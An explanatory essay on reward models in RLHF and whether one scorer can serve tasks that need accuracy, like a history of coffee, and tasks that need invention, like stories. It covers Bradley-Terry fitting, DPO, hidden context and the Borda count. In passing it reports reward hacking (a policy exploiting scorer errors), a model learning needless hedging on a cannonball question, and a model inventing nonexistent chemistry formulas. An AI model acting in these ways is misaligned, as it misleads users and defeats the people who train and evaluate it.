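# Can one reward model serve tasks that demand opposite behaviour?

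## What is a reward model, and why might one not be enough?

A reward model is a program that takes in a request and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use it to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits this method with the success of ChatGPT. A chatbot has to handle whatever people type into it, and a quality that improves one response can spoil another.

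*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a request that needs facts, "Please give me a brief history of coffee", with one that needs imagination, "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon". Both come from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote the requests. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed to the collection's 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Contributors ranked rival replies to the same message from best to worst. They could also rate a message for creativity or humour, but not for factual accuracy.

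Popular histories of coffee often begin with Kaldi, a goatherd who noticed around the year 850 that his goats grew lively after eating the red berries of a certain bush. The earliest known account of the goatherd dates from 1671 and doesn't name him. The name "Kaldi" seems to be a twentieth-century addition, and firm evidence of coffee as a drink starts only in the fifteenth century, among Sufis in Yemen. A response that reports Kaldi as history is therefore wrong, and anyone who copies it into a school essay will repeat the error. The pig story, however, needs invented details, such as the pig's name, its reason for going to the moon and its means of transport. A response limited to the historical record could say only that no pig has been to the moon, which wouldn't help the person who asked.

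### How developers make and use a reward model

Few people could write a formula for a good story or a good short history, but most can say which of two they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences to train a language model. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy.

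The standard worked example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text of a request). For the reward model, they used a second set of about 33,000 prompts. A labeller ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking supplied between six and 36 comparisons between pairs of responses.

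The scorer itself started out as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed its final layer, which normally picks the next fragment of text, and trained what was left to output one number for a prompt and a response. To connect these numbers with the labellers' choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid( r(x, first) − r(x, second) )

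Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for the coffee prompt, the response that begins with the Sufis of Yemen scores 2.0 and the one that begins with Kaldi scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose the Yemen response about 82 times in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because, as Lambert points out, only differences matter, and a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

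Fitting the scorer means adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the chosen response. In the coffee example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the labeller chose Yemen and about 1.70 if the labeller chose Kaldi. If labellers repeatedly chose Kaldi, its score would rise regardless of the historical evidence. The scorer learns the labellers' preferences, which reflect the truth about coffee only as far as the labellers knew it or looked it up.

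Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some labellers and tested them on others. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the models predicted a new labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would.

In the third step the human judges drop out. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels at all. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as:

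reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

In this expression, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to it, π_start is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is there because a fitted scorer only approximates human judgement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the policy can exploit the scorer's errors, so that scores rise while the responses get no better.

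InstructGPT used one reward model for every task. Labellers classed 45.6% of the prompts in the reward data as text generation, a category whose sample prompt asks for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, and another 12.4% as open questions. But Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination only on tasks where the response should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, such as summaries. On those tasks the rate was 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. Leaving out fiction is sensible, since stories are meant to contain invented details, but it meant that people had to separate the tasks before they measured anything.

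The same project gives an example of how a preference may spread through a shared reward model. Labellers were told to reward epistemic humility, which means being open about what one does not know. When a user asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. The pumpkin would most likely explode, so this caution was unhelpful. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. They chose the example to illustrate a fault and did not measure how common it was, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Still, the same reward model also had to score answers to questions that do call for caution, such as one about a disputed date.

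### Other ways to supply the reward

InstructGPT uses a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, often on two responses side by side. In the simplest case, it is an ordinary language model with instructions on how to judge. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, in which the judging model must consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The instructions don't specify whether accuracy or creativity matters more when a response has plenty of one and little of the other, so the judging model has to infer that from the request.

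Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate scorer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the penalised reward above. The policy that maximises it has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

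r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ) + a term that depends on x alone

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The formula then gives the chance that a person prefers one response to the other in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so developers can fit the policy directly to the recorded choices. This saves a stage of training. It is still unclear whether one set of preferences can cover different tasks, because pairs about coffee and pairs about pigs still train the same policy through the same formula.

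Some tasks can be scored without preferences. *What Broke & Why* contrasts learned scorers with automatic checkers, which are programs that test whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, a piece of code passes its tests, or a given fact is present. A checker returns the same score every time and uses very little compute, and developers can see exactly what it pushes the policy towards. The guide recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not. A program could confirm that a history of coffee mentions Yemen and the fifteenth century, but it would probably miss an imaginary goatherd unless someone had told it to look for one. The pig request has no known answer for a program to check against.

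Rubrics lie in between. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A language model judges the response against each one, and a program combines the results into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, but one that depends heavily on the judging model.

Developers already combine these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference. The developers also give zero reward to responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims. This rule suits the history of coffee, but not a spoof of a scholarly article, which would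 need fabricated citations.

### Variation across tasks and variation across people

People who say one reward model is not enough may mean that the same person wants different things on different tasks, or that different people want different things on the same task. Gârbacea (2026) raises both problems in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Users may want elaboration and stylistic flair in creative writing but accuracy and clarity in answers to factual questions, and one user may want a different answer when making a critical decision than when idly exploring a topic. People also differ in values and taste. Gârbacea imagines a group in which 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer responses with careful caveats, and argues that training on the average preference will serve the 60% and fail the rest.

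Gârbacea concludes that models should learn the preferences of individuals. That remedy fits the second complaint much better than the first, because solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A reward model trained only on one person's judgements has no disagreement between people to average away, but it must still mark Kaldi down in a history and reward an equally fanciful detail in a story. A reward model that recognises every task perfectly will still have to serve two readers of the same pig story, one who wants jokes and one who wants to be moved.

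In the notation r(x, y), x is the request and y is the response, so the scorer receives both. The notation has no variable for the person, and Barreto, Dumoulin and Mao (2025) write in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that the usual reward function "does not distinguish between people". Their design adds information about the person by describing each one as a weighting of general features of a response. Including the request in the formula doesn't guarantee that a trained scorer's judgement will change much with it, so researchers have to measure how much it does.

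In principle, changing only the task or only the reader separates the two kinds of variation. If the same reader compares the same two openings for the history of coffee, Yemen and Kaldi, but the request becomes "Tell me a bedtime story about coffee", the better response becomes the worse one. The task caused this preference reversal. If the ranking changes with the reader while the request and its purpose stay the same, the cause is the person.

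Real cases can be harder to sort, because a request seldom states everything that matters. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons of responses call for non-basic judgements, since further information could reverse them. For example, the better response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. If a doctor and a patient agree about which response suits each of them, the difference lies in the context (who is asking, and what for) and not in their values, even though it looks like variation between people. Such context is called hidden context when it shaped the labellers' choices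 but is never given to the scorer.

A low rate of agreement between labellers is hard to interpret. Pitis and colleagues cite rates of about 65% on comparisons of two responses, and they trace inconsistent judgements to incomplete instructions and to people with different aims. A reward model cannot distinguish these causes from the choices alone. If 60 labellers in 100 pick the first response, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best with a score difference of about 0.41, whether the other 40 had different tastes or pictured a different user. Disagreement may also be missing from the data altogether. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons went to a single labeller to save money, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

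## Does good behaviour really differ from task to task?

The history of coffee and the pig on the moon are convenient examples because hardly anyone would disagree about them. But they don't show that wanted behaviour varies across everyday requests, or that it differs in more than subject matter. The evidence on both points comes from a large record of what one family of models did, rules that developers have published for their models, and philosophical work on conversation.

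### What Claude expressed in ordinary use

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, a family of models from their employer, Anthropic. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 (44%) in which the response depended more on interpretation than on facts. A language model sorted the conversations, and human reviewers who checked a sample found the sorting 94% accurate.

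A value here means any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. Suppose a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them. If Claude suggests ways to reshape the role, it expresses "personal agency". If it suggests treating the mismatch as a chance to build new skills, it expresses "professional growth". Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values in each conversation, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku named the task. This produced 3,307 distinct values, and human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

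To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues counted how often each pair occurred together and compared the count with what chance would produce. Their measure is the adjusted Pearson residual:

residual = (O − E) / √( E (1 − p_value)(1 − p_task) )

O is the observed count and E is the count expected if values and tasks were unrelated. The two p's are the value's and the task's shares of all observations. Scores above 4.33 counted as significant. The pairing of "historical accuracy" with the analysis of controversial historical events scored 24.55, and the pairing of "creative collaboration" with science fiction scored 20.73. Relationship advice was associated with "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect", and discussions of technology ethics were associated with "human agency".

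A high residual means that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, but the value may still be rare within the task. Suppose that, out of 100,000 observations, 1,000 concern one value and 1,000 concern one task. About 10 would be expected by chance to concern both. If 60 do, the residual is about 16, far above the threshold, although 94% of the observations for that task concern other values. Some links may also be close to automatic, because the model that named the values worked from the conversation itself, and a label such as "historical accuracy" partly describes the topic.

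Other values appeared in almost all tasks. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Huang and colleagues measured how much each value varied across tasks by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. "Transparency" varied least, at 1.23. That is still a lot of variation, though part of it may only reflect how common each task is.

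The study records what Claude expressed, which may differ from what users wanted. Someone who asked for relationship advice and heard about healthy boundaries might have preferred sympathy. Anthropic had trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the results partly reflect that training. Claude models also did the labelling, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be predisposed to find helpfulness. The study has a bigger gap on the contrast between fact and fiction, because its filter removed conversations that rest mainly on facts, probably including plain requests for something like a history of coffee. The nearest remaining comparison, between controversial history and science fiction, fits the idea that accuracy matters more in history, but nobody compared two responses to judge which was better.

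### What developers ask of their models

Published rules are more direct evidence of what is wanted, at least by the company that wrote them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, generally requires all factual claims to be correct, but makes an exception for situations "where a reasonable user would not expect veracity", such as creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't apply to invented details in a story, such as how the pig travels.

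For brainstorming and entertainment, OpenAI asks for "delightful surprise" and a willingness to take some risks, but says creativity should not come at the expense of truthfulness. Taken literally, that would rule out the pig story, so truthfulness presumably means something closer to not misleading the user.

One of OpenAI's examples is a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the same two responses change rank when the prompt changes. A developer asks for a simple web form and adds that the answer should have no markdown formatting, the markup that chatbots use for headings and code blocks. The right response is the bare code, because a program will probably read it. A response that opens with "Sure!" and puts the code in a formatted block is wrong. If the developer leaves out the words about formatting, OpenAI writes, "the desired behavior is flipped". The example suggests that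 reversals also occur in mundane work that has nothing to do with truth or imagination.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. The rules don't cover performative assertions, which both speakers know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. Claude may therefore write a persuasive essay it doesn't agree with, play a character, or tell a lie that the user has asked for. It may also explain what a tarot card means without adding a warning about whether tarot works, since the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask Claude whether it does. But Anthropic forbids white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, which many people would accept from a friend.

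The two companies' tests usually give the same result, but they could differ. For example, a user might ask the model to play a doctor and then take the character's advice as real. By Anthropic's definition, the advice is then no longer clearly performative, because one of the two speakers doesn't know it is a performance. OpenAI's test depends on whether a reasonable user would have expected the truth.

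These documents describe intended behaviour, so they are not evidence that the models follow them or that users agree with them. The OpenAI rules quoted here date from October 2025, and the company revised the document again in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises in a user's question and clarity about what a model can do, among other things, but none mentions fiction.

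### Why the norms of conversation might vary

The philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as a cooperative activity and held that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. *In Conversation with AI* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that these maxims need refining before anyone can use them to judge a chatbot, because conversations have different goals. That is a reason to expect good behaviour to differ from task to task.

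The aim of scientific conversation is to understand or predict what happens in the world. A model that assists with it should make only claims backed by enough evidence, or state how confident it is. A model that moderates a political discussion has to help people who disagree live together, so toleration, civility and respect matter more. In storytelling, where the aim is novelty and originality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow more make-believe, though they still want protection against malicious content that people pass off as creative.

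This argument rests on the purposes of conversation, not on measurements of what people prefer. Its strength is that it explains the developers' exceptions, since an invented detail defeats the purpose of a scientific exchange but serves that of a story. It is less helpful when one conversation has several purposes, as when a novelist asks whether a plot device is physically possible. Grice also put a single principle above the maxims, that a speaker should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. Someone could therefore accept everything Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write about science, politics and stories and still hold that good conversation follows one norm everywhere.

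### One value or several?

On that view, the value stays the same and only the conduct changes. The obvious candidate for that value is to avoid misleading people. Presenting the Kaldi legend as history would violate it, because readers would come away with a false belief. The pig story is fine because it wouldn't mislead anyone. Anthropic comes close to this position, since it wants honesty to work almost like an absolute constraint but doesn't count the sentences of a story as sincere claims.

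The results in *Values in the Wild* fit this reading about as well as they fit the idea that values vary. Huang and colleagues found thousands of specific values but could sort many of them under the three broad aims of Claude's training, with "historical accuracy" under honesty and "elderly welfare" under harmlessness. They also found autonomy as "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "team autonomy" at work. Values therefore appear to depend heavily on the task when counted by specific label, but much less when grouped by broad aim.

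Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements gives a better test than counting. A basic judgement is meant to hold whatever the circumstances. Sen pointed out that one case in which people give up a judgement shows it is non-basic for them, but no list of cases can prove that a judgement is basic, since people might give it up in a case not yet considered.

The rule "a response should contain no false statements" doesn't hold for every task, because almost everyone drops it for the pig story. The rule "a response should not mislead the user" is harder to reject. Detective writers deliberately mislead their readers about the murderer, but the readers have agreed to that. Anthropic's definition of deception allows for such cases, since it covers only false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

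In one example from OpenAI's rules, a developer tells the model to call itself Fred and not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks whether it does, OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The question is sincere, and the answer leaves a false impression that the user never agreed to. Explicit instructions can override OpenAI's rule against lying, so in its published rules not misleading the user is a non-basic judgement. Anthropic is stricter. A company can give Claude another name, and Claude can decline to confirm what it is, but it must never directly deny being Claude.

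The single-value reading has another difficulty. "A pig went to the moon and came back" misleads nobody, yet it is a poor story. Explaining why a livelier version is better requires a value such as originality, which matters a great deal in a bedtime story and much less in a short history of coffee. A defender could propose a more general value, such as giving people what they asked for. That covers both cases, but it can't rank responses until we know what the person wanted.

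The single-value reading is therefore convincing for truthfulness but weak for originality. A constant rule against misleading people explains why a model may invent a rocket for a pig in a story but not a citation for a student, and it can guide behaviour in tasks nobody listed in advance. But the importance of originality does seem to change with the task.

The dispute matters less for a reward model, because the model scores responses rather than values. On either reading, the better response changes with the task. Pitis and colleagues write the usefulness of a response as u(i, y), where i is the user's intention and y is the response. The function stays the same, but a different intention can reverse the order of two responses. The prompt gives only partial information about the intention, so a labeller has to guess the rest. Pitis and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind these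 guesses may become embedded in the trained model. If labellers took "Tell me about Kaldi" as a request for the legend, a model trained on their choices could learn to favour the legend without any sign that the labellers had made an assumption.

### Is an invented detail a hallucination?

The answer depends on how one defines hallucination. *Valuable Hallucinations* (Chen and Wang, 2025) gives a common definition: "unfaithful, fabricated, inconsistent, or nonsensical content". The pig's rocket is fabricated, so this definition, read literally, would make every short story a hallucination. If the term covers only false content that a response presents as true, the rocket doesn't qualify.

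The narrower definition seems more useful, but it shouldn't exempt stories altogether. If the user asked for a story about a pig and the response is about a goat, it is unfaithful to the request. If the pig is called Rosie on the first page and Hamish on the second, with no explanation, the story is inconsistent. Neither fault depends on the historical record, so a writer who is free to make up almost anything can still commit both.

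Chen and Wang, by contrast, accept that the inventions are hallucinations but argue that some are valuable. They define a valuable hallucination as a proposition that is not true at present but could be realised. They write this as ¬p ∩ q, where ¬p covers propositions that don't describe reality and q covers those that are realisable. Their example is a set of drawings for a building that doesn't exist but that someone could build. They also cite other research, including Yuan and Färber's (2025) finding that hallucinations can improve a language model's performance on drug discovery tasks. The case for tolerating some invention is reasonable, since every new design describes something that doesn't exist yet.

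Their experiment gives it little support. They put 450 questions from HalluQA, a test of hallucination, to a model called Qwen2.5 in two ways. One version simply asked for an answer. The other told the model to describe its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information. Chen and Wang then judged the responses by hand:

| | Plain request | Request with reasoning and confidence |
|---|---|---|
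| Responses without hallucination | 326 | 349 |
| Responses with hallucination | 124 | 101 |
| Valuable hallucinations among them | 8 | 8 |

Chen and Wang report that the share of valuable hallucinations rose from 6.45% to 7.92% with longer instructions, but only because the total number of hallucinations fell. The longer instructions made the model more accurate, while the number of valuable hallucinations stayed at eight. Eight cases are also too few to establish a difference of one and a half percentage points, particularly when a person has to decide which ones are valuable.

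Another problem is that the definition excludes most fantasy. A pig that flies to the moon in a homemade rocket, for example, isn't realisable in any ordinary sense. Chen and Wang propose that human raters should rank responses with no hallucinations first, responses with valuable hallucinations second, and all others last. That order makes sense for HalluQA, which is a set of questions with answers. If it were applied to stories under the broad definition of hallucination, it would favour those with the least invention.

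Their main example also shows why the setting matters. Someone asked for an explanation of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, which don't exist. The model replied that the letters stood for concentration, composition, cross-interaction and curvature, and explained the formulas in detail. Chen and Wang suggest that this could inspire new research. Perhaps it could, but the person had asked a factual question and would have believed that the invented chemistry was real. The model could have kept the idea without deceiving the person by first saying that no such formulas exist, then offering the four terms as a speculative scheme. The model's confidence would not have been a reliable warning either. Among the responses to the longer instructions, Chen and Wang found a correlation of only 0.009 between the model's confidence and how free of hallucination its answer was.

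### Requests that mix fact and invention

Many requests mix fact and fiction. Suppose someone asks for the opening chapter of a novel set among the Sufis of Yemen in 1450, with a short author's note at the end. The model may invent the narrator, the conversation and the weather, but the narrator shouldn't eat tomatoes, which hadn't yet crossed the Atlantic from the Americas. In the author's note, a sentence about when coffee drinking began is a sincere claim and has to be true. A scorer that treats the whole response as fiction will overlook the tomatoes, and one that treats it all as fact will penalise the invented narrator. A single label is too coarse for such a request, but sorting individual sentences automatically has also proved difficult.

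Which background facts matter depends on the book. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi, imagining a novel about one of Wellington's battles, would want to hear that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke was at the other end of the field at that moment. The commenter adds that a writer who cares about the timing of the battle but wants to play with the weapons might want the reverse. Both writers could send the model the same request but need opposite corrections. What they are trying to do is hidden context unless they explain it.

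False sentences in satire may look exactly like factual ones. In an example from OpenAI, a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics. The approved response cites the Ministry of Finance as reporting that unemployment fell to 2.3% and inflation dropped by 50%. OpenAI says this isn't lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The same sentence would be a serious error in answer to "What was the unemployment rate last quarter?" If the user interrupts the satire to ask for the real figure, they expect the truth again, and the model has to stop inventing.

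A user who asks for satire knows that the statistics in it are false, but someone who finds the article on social media may not. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so whether Claude should help with something that could deceive other people is a question about harm. A reward model for such requests may therefore have to give a response a lower score because of its likely effect on other readers, even when the response does exactly what the user asked and doesn't mislead the user.

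A brainstorm of hypotheses is harder to divide up. Suppose a historian asks for possible reasons why coffee spread beyond Yemen. The model might suggest that pilgrims carried the habit home from Mecca, or that merchants promoted it to sell more beans. Neither suggestion has to be true, because the historian wants ideas to investigate, and a list with only the safest explanation would be of little use. Chen and Wang's argument for tolerating invention is most persuasive in this mixed case. But if the model supports the idea about pilgrims with a diary from 1480, the diary has to exist, because citing it is a claim about evidence and the historian might spend a week looking for it.

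An answer's wording can separate reported information from speculation. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer distinguishes what reports suggest from what the company might also be interested in, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating a motive as fact counts as a violation, and so does dismissing the question as speculation. A scorer that rewarded only confirmed statements would push the model towards dismissing such questions, while one that rewarded only interesting ideas would push it towards inventing a motive.

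## Can a single reward function express opposite preferences?

It can, provided that the prompt reveals the task. The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the response, so the same response may score high after one prompt and low after another. For an accurate reply about the Sufis of Yemen and an invented one about a goatherd and some dancing goats, the scores could be:

| Prompt | Accurate reply | Invented reply |
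|---|---|---|
| "Please give me a brief history of coffee" | 2 | −1 |
| "Tell me a bedtime story about coffee" | −1 | 2 |

The scores in each row differ by 3, and sigmoid(3) is about 0.95. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labellers will pick the accurate reply about 95% of the time when the prompt asks for a history, and the invented reply just as often when it asks for a story. The rows don't conflict, because the formula only compares scores within a row.

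The objection that no scorer can reward both accuracy and invention is correct for a scorer that takes only the response as input, and for some scorers that also take the prompt. Suppose the score is a sum, r(x, y) = f(y) + c(x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The gap between the two replies is then f(accurate) − f(invented) on every prompt, so their ranking never changes. Reversing the ranking requires an interaction, meaning that the prompt changes how much some feature of the response counts. In the simplest version, r(x, y) = w(x) · a(y), where a(y) measures historical accuracy and the weight w(x) is positive for the history and negative for the bedtime story. A scorer built from a language model processes the prompt and the response as one text, so it can in principle represent such a weight.

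Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found by accident that a single reward model can apply two conflicting criteria when the prompts reveal which one applies. *Distributional Preference Learning* used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which labellers judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The two criteria often give opposite rankings when a user asks for something dangerous. The reward models weren't told which criterion applied, but most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on both parts learned to recognise the type of prompt and judged the responses accordingly. This spoiled the planned experiment, which was about missing information, so Siththaranjan and colleagues scrambled the labels. They describe the episode in an appendix but give no figures,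 so it doesn't show how reliable the models were.

### Scores from different tasks have no common scale

The table could have used other numbers, because only differences within a prompt affect the predictions. We could add 100 to both scores in the story row or, more generally, replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x) for any function c. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the two functions also have the same optimal policy under the penalised reward. This is because a policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it has received. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

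This freedom is convenient for a general reward model. Nobody has to weigh historical accuracy against humour, because histories are never compared with stories. But if a story scores 102 and a history scores 2, you can't tell from the scores which is better of its kind. This matters when developers use scores to filter a mixed collection of responses. If every story's score had 100 added and they kept the top 30% of responses as training data, they would keep mostly stories.

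In practice the constants are less arbitrary than the formula allows. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. With six published reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of separately written responses to the same prompt. This did not change the rankings within any prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop came from one of the three models trained only on pairwise choices, which do not determine the constant. The constants must therefore have carried some information about quality, perhaps because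 the same parameters score every prompt.

That isn't enough to make scores comparable between tasks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also set a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. For five of the six models, the same cut-off kept between 46% and 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2, a related dataset.

Developers can constrain the constants by training on ratings as well as choices. In a further experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small scorers with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the scorer with the target selected responses rated 0.118 points higher, even though it was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% of pairs correct against 76.1%). Developers can also compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based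 Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. For coffee and pigs, though, a labeller would have to decide whether one reply is better as a history than the other is as a story, which seems harder than comparing two replies to the same prompt.

### When the prompt does not reveal the task

So far each prompt has said what it is for. "Tell me about Kaldi" doesn't. Suppose 70% of the people who send it want to enjoy the tale, and for them the invented reply is mildly better, by 1 unit on the Bradley-Terry scale. The other 30% are writing an essay, and for them the accurate reply is better by 6 units. The readers of the tale will choose the accurate reply with probability sigmoid(−1), or about 0.269, and the essay writers with probability sigmoid(6), or about 0.998. If the reward model sees only the prompt and the two replies, the purpose is hidden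 context, and the accurate reply wins

0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.998 ≈ 0.488

or 48.8% of the comparisons. The best-fitting score difference is log(0.488 / 0.512), which favours the invented reply by about 0.05. Average utility points the other way. The accurate reply is better by 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 units on average, because the essay writers lose far more from a false answer than the others gain from a livelier one.

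Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 48.8% more precisely. Higher stakes wouldn't help either. If the accurate reply were better for the essay writers by 60 units rather than 6, it would still win only 48.8% of the time overall, because the essay writers already choose it almost every time. Each comparison records only which reply someone prefers, so once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes the win rate.

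Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training the policy can magnify small errors in the reward. Under the penalised reward, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the higher-scoring reply over the other by e^(difference in score/β). If β is 0.01, even a gap of 0.05 makes the invented reply about 150 times more likely, relative to the accurate one, than it was under the starting model.

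A different fitting method couldn't recover the average from these data either. In a second population where everyone finds the invented reply better by 0.05, the accurate reply would also win 48.8% of comparisons. The two populations would produce identical data, even though the accurate reply is better on average only in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can always rank responses by average utility.

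The proof assumes that each comparison is considered in isolation. Several comparisons from the same person with the same purpose would give more information, because an essay writer would pick the accurate reply nearly every time, while a reader of the tale would pick it only about one time in four. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such repeated comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many are needed to rank language models by average utility.

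### The Borda count

With two replies, the fitted model simply favours the one that wins more often. With three or more, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule with the name of the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below. For a reward model, the Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against the other responses that labellers might have compared it with:

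Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the data are unlimited and the scorer is free to give each response any score. At the best fit, a small change to r(y) can't reduce the training penalty, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to r(y) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

Borda(y) = average over z of sigmoid( r(y) − r(z) )

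The average win rate that the model predicts for y must equal y's average win rate in the data. This predicted rate increases with r(y), and every response faces the same rivals z, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This can produce a strange ranking even when most people agree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses and people who always choose whichever is better for them:

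| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of cases, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 in 90% of cases, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 in every case | 2 | 0.33 |

Response A has the highest average and beats each of the others in 60% of cases, but the fitted model ranks B first because B beats C so often. The Borda count uses the share of rivals a response beats in each context and ignores the margin. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as a preference for broad acceptability, which critics of the rule say can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. If a prompt doesn't specify its purpose, a story that offends nobody could outscore one that most readers love.

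Changing the voting rule helps in some cases. Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Response A would then come first, but the invented reply about Kaldi would still win because it has a majority of 51.2%.

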